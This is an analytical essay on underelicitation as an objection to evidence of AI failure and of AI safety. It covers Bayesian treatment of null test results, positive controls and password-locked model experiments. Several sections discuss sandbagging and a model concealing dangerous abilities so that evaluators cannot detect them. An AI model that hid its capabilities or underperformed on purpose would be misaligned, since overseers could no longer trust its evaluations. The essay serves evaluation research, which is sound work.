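# Underelicitation as an objection to evidence of AI failure and evidence of AI safety

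## The objection that a test did not try hard enough

Underelicitation means testing an AI model with too little effort, or the wrong kind of effort, so that the result understates what the model can do. When someone concludes from a failed test that a model lacks an ability, critics object that the testers did not try hard enough to get good work out of the model. They make the same objection to "chatbots cannot triage patients" and to "this model cannot help make a weapon".

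This objection has been raised against evidence of both AI failure and AI safety. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, OpenAI's consumer health tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, objected that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all undereliciting their models and so underestimating their capabilities.

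The triage paper is a failure study, a study whose main finding is that an AI system did a useful task badly. DeepMind's statement is an inability claim, a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, offered as a reason to call the model safe.

### What elicitation covers

Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model to show what it can do. They write the prompt, choose the tools, set how long the model may run and how many attempts it gets, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. A language model on its own only continues a text. To repair a computer program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory, passes its commands to a computer, returns the results, and prompts the model for the next step. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it does with better elicitation.

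Most of these choices leave the model unchanged, but any of them can decide the outcome. A model may fail because a bug in the scaffold cut off the end of its instructions, because it declined a request that sounded harmful, or because it submitted an unchecked answer with most of its running allowance unused. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, classes all of these as "spurious" failures, which a bug fix, a little training or a better scaffold will remove. "Real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR also allows for trade-offs, where a fix for one task makes performance on another worse. For example, an agent that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of allowance before it finishes. METR offered the scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures fall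 into these categories.

A model that fails a test can pass it just by running for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the exercise on a budget below 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the reported figure as a lower bound. But a larger budget does not help on every test. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

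The evidence on scaffolds is mixed too. Epoch AI (2025) reported that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks, using two other models. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, and nearly all the differences could have been due to chance, although the number of tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold. Knowing that another scaffold exists is therefore not enough to estimate how much a particular test missed.

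### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a model does in a test depends on the elicitation as well as on the model's abilities.
2. In this test the model failed under one particular elicitation.
3. Some other elicitation, open to the people the claim is about, could well have produced a success, and the testers did not rule this out.
4. So the failure does not show that the model lacks the ability.

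The same argument can be used to defend ChatGPT Health, if "the ability" is recognising a medical emergency, or to criticise a safety report, if it is guiding a novice through making a pathogen. No step in the argument depends on whether anyone wants the model to have the ability. A reader who accepts the reasoning in one case and rejects it in the other therefore needs to identify a factual difference between the two tests.

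Refusals probably lower weapons scores more than triage scores, because developers train models to refuse requests about weapons. But triage scores can also depend on how the test is set up. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the triage cases on other models and found that the answer format changed some results drastically, though natural free-text conversation did not improve accuracy overall.

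The objection depends on the claim that other elicitation could well have succeeded. Elicitation matters in every test of a language model, so pointing this out gives no reason to doubt a particular test. Rerunning the test with better elicitation can support the claim much better. Stein-Perlman cites a case in which Meta tested a model on cyberattack tasks and other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, raising the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thought Meta was right that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's test was not good evidence for that conclusion.

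The objection only removes a reason to think the model can't do the task. Someone who wants to recommend a chatbot for triage still needs evidence that it triages well.

Writers on safety cases have already put the disputed step on paper. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) spells out what such a case must establish if it rests on inability:

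- A red team, people who deliberately search for harmful behaviour, has worked out how the unrestricted model could cause unacceptable outcomes.
- The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out those plans.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.
- That training reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the model has.
- The model will stay unable as it learns or as people modify it during its time in use.
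- The red team is about as good as users and AI systems at thinking up dangerous strategies.

An objector who alleges underelicitation denies that the training reliably brings out the ability. A failure study whose headline claim is that a model "cannot" do something must similarly assume that its test would reliably reveal the ability if the model had it, but it usually leaves this assumption unstated. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, treats a capability claim that does not report how the ability was elicited as a claim only about the configuration tested, and finds that such claims are typical in the literature.

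Safety arguments can have the same flaw. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample argument that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports it with training that makes the model refuse. According to METR, a small amount of further training is likely to remove refusals. A model that refuses may still have the ability to cause harm, so its refusals are poor evidence for a claim about every possible modification.

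### Three claims inside "the model can do it"

People on both sides often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Triage | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it under the best known elicitation | Some set-up gets the right level of urgency out of the model | Some set-up gets usable instructions out of the model |
| It does it for a given target user | A worried person typing at home gets the right advice | A novice without laboratory training gets far enough to matter |
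| It will do it unprompted in deployment | The model raises the alarm when a user mentions chest pain in passing | The model, at work on some other job, starts on a weapon that nobody asked for |

One genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the best known elicitation, because this requires only one working set-up. After a failure, a different prompt, a longer run or a second attempt may still work. Testers could rule out the ability completely only by failing with every possible set-up, and nobody can try them all. Failures after serious effort are still evidence against the ability, and the more likely the tests were to reveal the ability, the stronger that evidence is.

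The success has to be genuine, though. METR warns testers about lucky guesses and solutions that the model memorised in training. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, add that the scaffold can produce a success with almost no contribution from the model. This matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to restrict the model, but little to someone worried about what the model and scaffold can do together.

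The claim about a target user, the person or group whose use of the model is in question, is about how often such people get the result when they use the model as they really would. One impressive transcript is little evidence of that. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that many laypeople do not know how to use a chatbot's medical knowledge effectively. "You should have prompted it better" can be a good objection to a study whose set-up no patient would ever use, but it fails against a study of these laypeople, because their prompting is part of what the study set out to measure.

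Whether a test of weapons risk tried hard enough depends on which attackers the safety claim covers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testers as stand-ins who must be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. A red team of a hundred full-time contractors probably outmatches any likely pool of lone terrorists, but it does not outmatch the whole community of people who tinker with openly released models. Novices are also becoming more capable. According to the UK government's account of AISI's December 2025 report, AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

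Whether a model will do something unasked depends on its dispositions as well as its abilities. A model that writes attack code after a week of prompting by experts may never do so in ordinary use. Redwood Research treats this as a separate kind of elicitation, in which testers ask how badly the model might behave if something in its everyday inputs triggers behaviour that the test did not. The model may itself obstruct such a test through strategic underperformance, also called sandbagging, in which it does worse than it could because of how people will use the result. Testers who then try harder with the same prompts may only get more failures.

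If no elicitation could bring out an ability, no user would obtain it and it would not appear in deployment, but an ability that never appears in deployment might still be elicited. Inability is an attractive basis for a safety case because the developer would not have to show that its safeguards hold. But testers know only the best elicitation methods available at the time, and users may find better ones after release.

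### Underclaiming and the evals gap

Researchers raised this objection to failure studies before most current systems existed. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman 2021, formally published in 2022) uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are. Many of Bowman's examples involve old models. In 2017, two researchers showed that small additions to a passage could fool the reading-comprehension systems of the time. On one version of their test, the best system they studied scored 39, and a system from 2019 scored 69. Later papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference and found none that examined a model newer than summer 2019.

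Strictly speaking, testing an outdated model is a different fault from underelicitation, which is the poor handling of the right model. In both cases, the mistake is to conclude from a failure in one configuration that the technology itself fails. Bowman asked anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly weaker than the state of the art, and whether the testers designed the test to trick it. Bowman set no matching rule for successes, arguing that researchers are likely to repeat a success deliberately with each new generation of models but tend not to retest old failures.

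The corresponding phrase for safety tests is the "evals gap", which Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, put forward in 2024. It refers to the gap between the safety tests that exist and those that companies and governments need for high-stakes decisions. Much of the gap was simply a lack of tests, but elicitation was also part of it. Apollo held that testers had no principled way to quantify how hard they had tried, or to derive an upper bound on a model's abilities from a test result. It compared the problem to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its refusals. Developers search for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that the model resists them, but users then find one within hours or days.

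*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments, which use such tests to show that a system could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that these arguments would become less central as models crossed the danger thresholds. This shift has begun. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models, and concludes that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out any given harmful capability.

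### Who raises the objection, and what they stand to lose

Developers, who have customers and a reputation to protect, raise this objection when a study of failures threatens a product, as OpenAI did over triage. Their users also have an interest. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures reported by OPB, and a study that understates how useful a tool is may put some of them off help they could have had. Clinicians who publish such studies worry that if "it would have worked with better prompts" excuses every failure, patients will be harmed by the failures that are real.

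In disputes over dangerous capabilities, the developer is usually the one who faces this objection. Outside evaluators and safety researchers argue that its test was too weak, because they fear an attack that a stronger test would have shown to be possible. A developer that agrees may have to build safeguards or delay a release, and if the fear proves unfounded, legitimate users will have waited unnecessarily for a useful model.

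OpenAI disputes a triage test of its health tool, saying the test was unlike real use. Stein-Perlman, in turn, faults OpenAI for giving its models a single attempt at AI research tasks when real users often get several. OpenAI can consistently defend its health tool on these grounds if it holds its own safety tests to the same standard.

Critics of AI may be tempted to discourage the use of a harmful system by playing down what it can do. Bowman thought this would backfire, because an operator who sees the system working has little reason to trust people who said it could not, and is unlikely to listen when they describe real harms.

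## What a failed attempt can prove

How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how often the same test would fail on a model that has it. Weighing a null result, meaning a test in which the ability did not appear, requires two numbers. The detection rate, q₁, is the probability that the test reveals the ability in a model that has it. The false-report rate, q₀, is the probability that the test seems to reveal the ability in a model that lacks it, perhaps because of a lucky guess or a careless grader.

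### The weight of a null result

A model with the ability produces a null result with probability 1 − q₁, and a model without it does so with probability 1 − q₀. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the null result multiplies the odds that the ability is present by the ratio of these probabilities:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

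Take a tester who starts at even odds and uses a procedure that never gives a false report, so that q₀ is 0. If the detection rate is 0.2, the odds fall from 1 to 0.8, which is a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%. Better procedures do more:

| Detection rate (q₁) | Probability that the model has the ability, after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | just under 1% |

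The calculation is the same whether people want an ability or fear it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot can triage patients, and a study would detect that ability only 20% of the time. If the chatbot fails, the chance falls only to 44%, which does not justify the headline "chatbots cannot triage". With the same starting estimate and detection rate, a failed weapons test would leave a 44% chance that the model can guide a novice, which is too high to conclude that it has "no dangerous capability". If the detection rate were 90%, either failure would be substantial evidence and would lower the chance to 9%. That may be low enough for someone advising patients not to rely on a chatbot, and far too high for someone deciding whether to release a model that could help make a pathogen, because a mistake there could do much more harm.

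The starting odds matter too. A reader who was 90% sure that the model had the ability, perhaps because similar models have it, should still think it 47% likely after a null result from a procedure with a detection rate of 0.9. Two people who agree about the quality of a test can therefore draw different conclusions from its result. Someone who alleges underelicitation disputes only the detection rate.

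A high false-report rate also weakens a null result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares hypothetical red-team campaigns that all have a detection rate of 0.9. If the false-report rate is 0.1, a null result lowers the probability that the model is unacceptable from 50% to 10%. If the false-report rate is 0.85, the campaign usually reports a problem even when the model is acceptable, and a null result lowers that probability only to 40%. This is why Kaur thinks the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is the wrong measure of a red team, because it doesn't measure how often the same attacks would appear to work on a safe model.

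### Ten failures with one prompt

Testers can make up for a weak procedure by repeating it, if the attempts are independent, because each null result multiplies the odds by the same ratio. Ten null results at a detection rate of 0.2 multiply the odds by 0.8 ten times, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 10%, nearly as much as one null result at a detection rate of 0.9.

Running one prompt ten times rarely gives ten independent attempts. Suppose that, for a model with the ability, there is a 20% chance that the prompt works every time and an 80% chance that it never works. A single run still has a detection rate of 0.2. But once it has failed, the other nine runs will fail too, and the probability that the model has the ability stays at 44% however many times the testers repeat the prompt. A scaffold that cuts off the end of the instructions has this effect, because the fault spoils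 every run. Most real cases fall between this and full independence, since a second run gives the model another chance to avoid a random slip.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teams. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, though counting each prompt separately could make it look like a hundred. A second attempt means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

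Even a fixed list of prompts contains fewer independent attempts than prompts, because it often includes many versions of the same request. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, the list is equivalent to about 29% as many independent prompts.

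Reports do not always give readers enough information to make this correction. Anthropic tested Claude 2, an older model, on 328 prompts and reported in its model card that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of them. The company drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. As Kaur points out, the share of harmful responses is the rate that matters to users, because they receive responses, and readers cannot calculate it from the card.

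### Harms that are rare

The question is often how frequently a model gives harmful replies. A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving none in 520 independent prompts.

Kaur works out what such a clean result is worth by comparing two hypotheses. On one, the model's harm rate is p. On the other, it is a fraction r of that, such as half. If n independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the odds on the higher rate change by a factor of

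[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

This is the earlier formula, with the two harm rates in place of q₁ and q₀ and one factor for each prompt. With 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, and harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is 0.77. One harmful reply among the 520 would have multiplied the odds by 1.54 instead. Starting from even odds, Kaur's formulas give these probabilities that the model has the higher of the two rates:

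| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | After no harmful replies in 520 | After one harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is informative when harm is common, because the higher rate would have produced several failures, but it is almost worthless when harm is very rare, because a test of this size would probably come out clean at either rate. For 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure once the higher rate exceeds about 1 in 750. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

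A single failure, like a clean result, counts in the model's favour when the rate in question is above about 1 in 375. At a rate of 1 in 100, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful replies, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean result the stronger evidence, only for rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. These comparisons concern how often the model does harm. One reproducible example is almost enough to show that it can produce a particular harmful output at all.

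From the same formula, Kaur derives two theorems about what a clean test can establish. Suppose a regulator wants a clean test to multiply the odds on the higher rate by a factor of τ or less, and testers can run at most N independent prompts. The test can do this if the harm rate is above roughly −ln τ / [N(1 − r)], but not if it is below. With r at one half, cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 4,602 at 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 at 1 in 10,000. With the same r and a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean test cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons is that rare, because the rates are largely unmeasured. If it is, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the test set and rely on other evidence.

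A test with no failures always gives an upper bound on the failure rate. After 520 prompts with no harmful responses, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A company whose triage tool handled 520 independent cases without missing an emergency could claim only the same bound on its error rate. Both bounds cover only inputs like those in the test. Extending them to real use requires assuming that real inputs resemble the test inputs in the relevant way.

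Making each attempt more revealing is a more efficient way past the dividing line than adding prompts. If a campaign with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-report rate of 0.1 finds no harm, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 failed prompts from a list that draws harm at 1 in 1,000 from the riskier model and half as often from the safer one. Kaur chose those campaign figures as illustrations, not as estimates of what a real red team achieves.

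### Checking that the test could have worked

All of these calculations require a detection rate. To measure it, testers run the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability, and count how often the ability appears. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. If the ability appears in 18 of 20 independent runs, the best estimate of the rate is 0.9, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99. If testers start from even odds that the model under test has the ability, a null result leaves a probability between 1% and 24% that it does, depending on where in that range the true rate falls.

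Medical researchers ran into this problem with drug trials. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the FDA's edition of an international guideline, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Many kinds of carelessness reduce assay sensitivity by making the groups in a trial look more alike. For example, patients may skip doses, doctors may enrol people who do not have the disease, or other medicines may mask the effect.

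That carelessness hurts a company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo, so the company has a strong reason to run a good trial. But it can help a company trying to show that its drug is no worse than an established one, because two drugs will also look alike if neither worked in the trial. The FDA guideline warns that the incentive to avoid such errors is much weaker in trials meant to show no difference. It also notes that poor measurement adds random variation, which widens the margin of error and makes it harder to rule out a difference of a given size, so these companies still have some reason to be careful.

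AI testers have similar incentives. A developer demonstrating a product needs it to succeed and will work on the prompts until it does. A developer who wants to claim that a model can't do something gets the desired result from a sloppy test, and so does a critic writing a failure study. Random variation gives them a reason to run more attempts only if they have to state an upper bound on what the model can do, rather than just report that it failed, because a handful of attempts gives a loose bound.

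The guideline's main remedy is a trial with three groups, one each for the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, that is evidence that the new drug doesn't work. If neither beats the placebo, the trial could not have detected a working drug. Depression and anxiety drugs that have succeeded in many trials regularly fail to beat a placebo in others. A triage study could copy this design by running a system known to triage well and one known to triage badly through the same prompts and scoring.

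The FDA guideline applies the same reasoning to safety. Suppose that patients on a new drug and patients on a placebo have equally few heart problems. This is evidence that the drug is safe only if the trial would have detected heart problems had the drug caused them. Under the guideline, such a trial should ordinarily include a positive control, meaning a drug known to cause heart problems. In some cases, a documented record of similar trials detecting them may be enough. Similarly, a developer who reports that a model failed a weapons test needs either a positive control or a record of the same procedure finding the ability in other models.

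### When no control is good enough

A positive control helps only if it resembles the model under test. The developer of the most capable model in existence may have nothing comparable to use, and a control that displays its ability openly provides little evidence about a model that might hold back. The developer then has to argue indirectly that its procedure would have worked. Redwood Research compares red teams with the attackers they stand in for in cases of human misuse, and also describes what this indirect argument requires when the worry is that the model itself underperforms.

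One approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. The developer has to list the ways even this version might underperform: it might sandbag (deliberately do worse than it can), be reluctant to do dangerous tasks, or imitate what a typical person would write instead of doing its best. The developer then argues that training has removed most of these habits and that the rest are unlikely. Reluctance would probably appear throughout training and be removed if the training includes some dangerous tasks, but sandbagging on a few strategically important tests could survive.

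Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot think of the strategy, its scores continue the trend of earlier models, and it does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as models usually do. If a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, the gap may also look odd, though only to people who know what score to expect, and for some dangerous skills nobody does. If it underperforms on many tasks, it has to resist engineers' efforts to improve it at all of them. When its post appeared, Redwood Research doubted that models could manage targeted sandbagging, but this needs to be reassessed for each new generation.

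The other approach is to train the model on the dangerous task, or on tasks like it, and then test it. For this to bring out a hidden ability, three things have to be true:

- If the model would underperform on the test, it also underperforms during the training.
- Underperforming in training earns it a worse score.
- The training then removes the habit.

Each of these training methods can fail. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for the test. If the model holds back only on colluding with another AI, and that task is in the test, training won't correct this. Training on a worse measure of performance depends on human graders or demonstrators who can recognise or produce good work, and the model's best strategy may be one people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human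 participants did, so training them to copy the humans might have made them worse. A model that learns by trial and error can avoid trying its best strategies, so that training never rewards them. Overseers can counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does so competently.

Small doubts about each condition compound. If detection requires all three conditions and each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the detection rate is about 73%, and a null result lowers a 50% prior only to about 21%.

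Researchers can test the method on models they have deliberately built to underperform, and have measured detection rates this way. Redwood Research sees value in these tests, especially if the models hide their abilities in several different ways, but notes two limits. A model that learned to hold back on its own may use a different mechanism. Researchers can also only check whether training restores an ability they have already seen, so they learn nothing about abilities no one has managed to bring out.

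### A model that hides what it can do

There is a limit to what testers can learn from a model's behaviour, however hard they try. Mahran (2026) proves this in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, using a theory in which a model and its evaluator each sort inputs into groups and cannot tell apart the inputs within a group.

Mahran gives an example with twenty worked solutions to a problem. Each ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and each digit has one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. The evaluator reads only the final digit, so it cannot tell apart the two solutions that share a digit. A model that can follow the reasoning may answer as though it could not, and the evaluator cannot distinguish its replies from those of a model that really cannot follow it.

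Pretending to see more than it does is much harder for a model than pretending to see less. A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 cannot tell a solution ending in 8 from one ending in 3. If the evaluator asks about both and no single reply is right for both, the model will get at least one wrong unless it guesses at random. Its chance of guessing both correctly is at most one in four, and it shrinks as the evaluator repeats the questions.

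Behavioural tests therefore give a lower bound on a model's ability to tell things apart, but they give an upper bound only if the model cooperates. A better evaluator can raise the lower bound. If a second evaluator reads the reasoning, a cooperative model can show that it follows the reasoning too. But a model that hides this ability will fail the new questions exactly as the weaker model does. Mahran proves that if the imitation is exact, no behavioural test can expose it, even one that adapts its questions to the answers. An evaluator who treats failure as a sign of concealment does worse than chance in this setting, by accusing the honest weak model and clearing the one that pretends well enough to pass.

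In the earlier formula, the detection rate against a perfect imitator is zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would hide it perfectly. Then even a procedure that always works on cooperative models has a detection rate of only 0.9. If the odds that the model has the ability start out even, a null result still leaves a 9% chance that it does. Better prompts cannot lower that figure, which would fall only with evidence of another kind or a reason to think concealment less likely.

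The theorem proves less than it may seem to. Mahran shows that perfect imitation is possible in principle, not that any model manages it. An imitator has to know how the weaker model would behave, mistakes included, and be able to compute its replies. Telling inputs apart also takes much less ability than doing a task. A program that copies its input, for example, can tell all its inputs apart without understanding any of them. The theorem covers only behavioural tests of an unchanged model. Further training or adding random noise to the model's internal numbers produces a different model, so either can bring out abilities that behavioural tests of the original would miss. Evaluators can also check the model's answers against something it does not control, such as a system log it cannot write to.

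A chatbot has no obvious reason to hide that it can recognise a heart attack, but a model might have a reason to hide a dangerous skill if it expects to be restricted for showing it. If the testers put in equal effort, a null result can therefore be stronger evidence of inability in the triage study than in the weapons test.

### An objection that no result could answer

Someone determined to believe in an ability could explain away any failure by appealing to concealment or to a better prompt that nobody has tried yet. If no result could count against the ability, every test in effect has a detection rate of zero, and the objection no longer depends on how good a particular test was.

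Comparative psychologists, who study how different species learn, argued about a similar objection in the 1980s. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) held that nobody had yet demonstrated a difference in intellect between any two non-human vertebrate species. An animal might fail a test because it isn't hungry enough, can't see the stimuli well, or finds the movement awkward. Macphail called these factors "contextual variables". He had already argued in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) that they are hard to separate from intellect. On this view, the field's history consisted largely of researchers concluding from a failure that a species lacked an ability, then later finding that the species had it.

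The objection proved right in a notable case involving pigeons. In 1981, researchers reported that pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal has to remember which arms it has already emptied of food. They attributed the result to a poor memory for places. Macphail suspected that the set-up was responsible, noting that ring-doves, close relatives of pigeons, did well in a modified maze. In 1985, another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the original rats.

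When rats that had been running for 256 food pellets suddenly received 16, they became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman took this as a sign that rats form expectations about rewards and fish do not. Macphail replied that rats also fail to show the effect under some conditions, such as when the experimenter weakens the sugar solution they run for. Until someone could explain those failures in rats, the failures in goldfish proved little. Bitterman's later work had also shown that goldfish can form the kind of association that expectations were supposed to require.

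Bitterman answered in a commentary printed with the article. Competent experiments on goldfish had used food pellets, live worms and liquid food, and had measured swimming, striking a target and feeding, but had still not found the effect. Toads and painted turtles had given similar results. Bitterman complained that the goldfish failures were "explained away" by contextual variables and nothing else.

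Bitterman had the stronger argument about the goldfish. Failures across different foods and different measures are much closer to independent attempts than repeats of one experiment, so together they have a far higher detection rate. Bitterman had earlier proposed "systematic variation", in which the experimenter changes hunger, reward and other conditions one after another until lack of intellect is the only plausible explanation left. Macphail agreed that a long enough series of such failures would show a real difference, but never said how long it had to be. This made the objection harder to test than in the pigeon case, where it identified a fault in the set-up that other researchers could correct, and their result could have counted against the objection.

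Another published reply, Thomas's *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, proposes a way to make a single failure count as evidence. The experimenter gives the animal an easier and a harder version of a task, with the same objects, movements and rewards in both. If the animal succeeds on the easier version, poor eyesight or lack of hunger cannot explain its failure on the harder one.

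Thomas had tried this with rats, giving them 300 problems in which they had to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Each problem had five trials. Only a rat with a general idea of oddness could beat chance on the first trial of a new problem, but by the second trial a rat could use what it had just learned about those particular objects. The rats beat chance on second trials but never on first trials. Evidently they could perceive the objects and make the choice, and they wanted the reward. Thomas concluded that they showed no grasp of oddness itself.

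AI testers can use the same control by giving a model an easier task with the same tools, instructions and scoring. Success on the easier task rules out a broken tool, a cut-off prompt or a refusal to engage with the subject, but not problems that affect only the harder task, such as a running budget that is too small or a model that holds back only when the result matters.

Thomas also thought it unfair to demand a long record of failures, because journals were reluctant to publish them. One journal had rejected the rat study, and both a reviewer and the editor had mentioned its negative results. If failures go unpublished, an objector can always say that there are too few of them.

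Macphail's own conclusion also rested on a null result. Psychologists had looked for differences in intellect between species and, by Macphail's count, had found none. Macphail took this as grounds for accepting that there were none. H. B. Barlow, another commentator, replied that the differences presumably existed but had not been demonstrated. To rule them out, Macphail would have needed to show that the experiments could have detected a difference.

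More than thirty years later, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduced a collection of papers on how the hypothesis had held up. The three editors had written several of the papers themselves. Two papers recommended Bayesian methods, one of them specifically to separate real support for "no difference" from studies too weak to detect a difference. Virtually all the papers agreed with Macphail that species do not differ in the kinds of intellectual ability they have, and most accepted that contextual variables explain many apparent differences. But most rejected the stronger claim that species do not differ in degree, especially in how quickly they learn and how flexibly they use what they have learned.

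## Experiments on how much testers miss

Researchers can measure how much a test misses if they build the ability into a model themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to use a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Testing with the password showed what a model could do. They then tried to bring out the skill without it, as an outside tester would have to, and compared the two scores.

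By their definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. The password therefore stands in for the better prompt that someone alleging underelicitation says the testers failed to find.

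### Locking an ability

To hide programming skill, the researchers went through three steps:

1. They took Deepseek-7B-Coder, a small model that writes code fairly well, and trained it further on solutions by GPT-4. This gave them a strong programmer.
2. They trained a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one. It learned to attempt the problems, but its answers were poor.
3. They went back to the original Deepseek model and trained it on a mixture of examples. Where the password stood before and after a problem, the example showed the strong programmer's answer. Where there was no password, it showed the weak one's.

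The finished model writes good code when given the password and bad code otherwise. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models in much the same way on school and competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and explaining what is wrong with code. They also used a toy task in which a model applies a chain of simple functions to four digits. For the four realistic tasks, they used separate problems for locking the model, trying to unlock it and measuring the result, so that a model could not score well by remembering answers.

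### Recovering it without the password

The researchers tried two kinds of further training. In the first, testers train the locked model on demonstrations, which are worked answers written by someone else. In the second, testers have no good answers to show the model but can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they let it learn by trial and error. In one version, the researchers had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated the cycle 50 times.

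| What the testers had | How much hidden performance they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations, for tasks with long answers | Often most of it, from a single example |
| Good demonstrations, for multiple-choice questions | Most of it, from a few hundred examples |
| Demonstrations by a mediocre model | More than the mediocre model's own score, but often far less than the full amount, however many examples they used |
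| Only a way to mark answers right or wrong | Most of it for coding and code criticism, much less for mathematics |

Multiple-choice questions probably took so many examples because a single letter contains much less information than a long answer. Trial and error failed on mathematics because the locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, so it produced too few correct solutions for the training to reward. Trial and error recovered nothing from a model that the researchers had locked to produce random text.

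Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber skills by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that their result with mediocre demonstrations weakens the conclusions from such a test, because a model trained on a weaker model's work may perform well below its best.

Unlocking spread further than the researchers expected. Training on one branch of a subject usually restored performance on the other branches, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance on the locked subjects. So testers may not need demonstrations of the exact task, but they do need some from an area where the model is underperforming.

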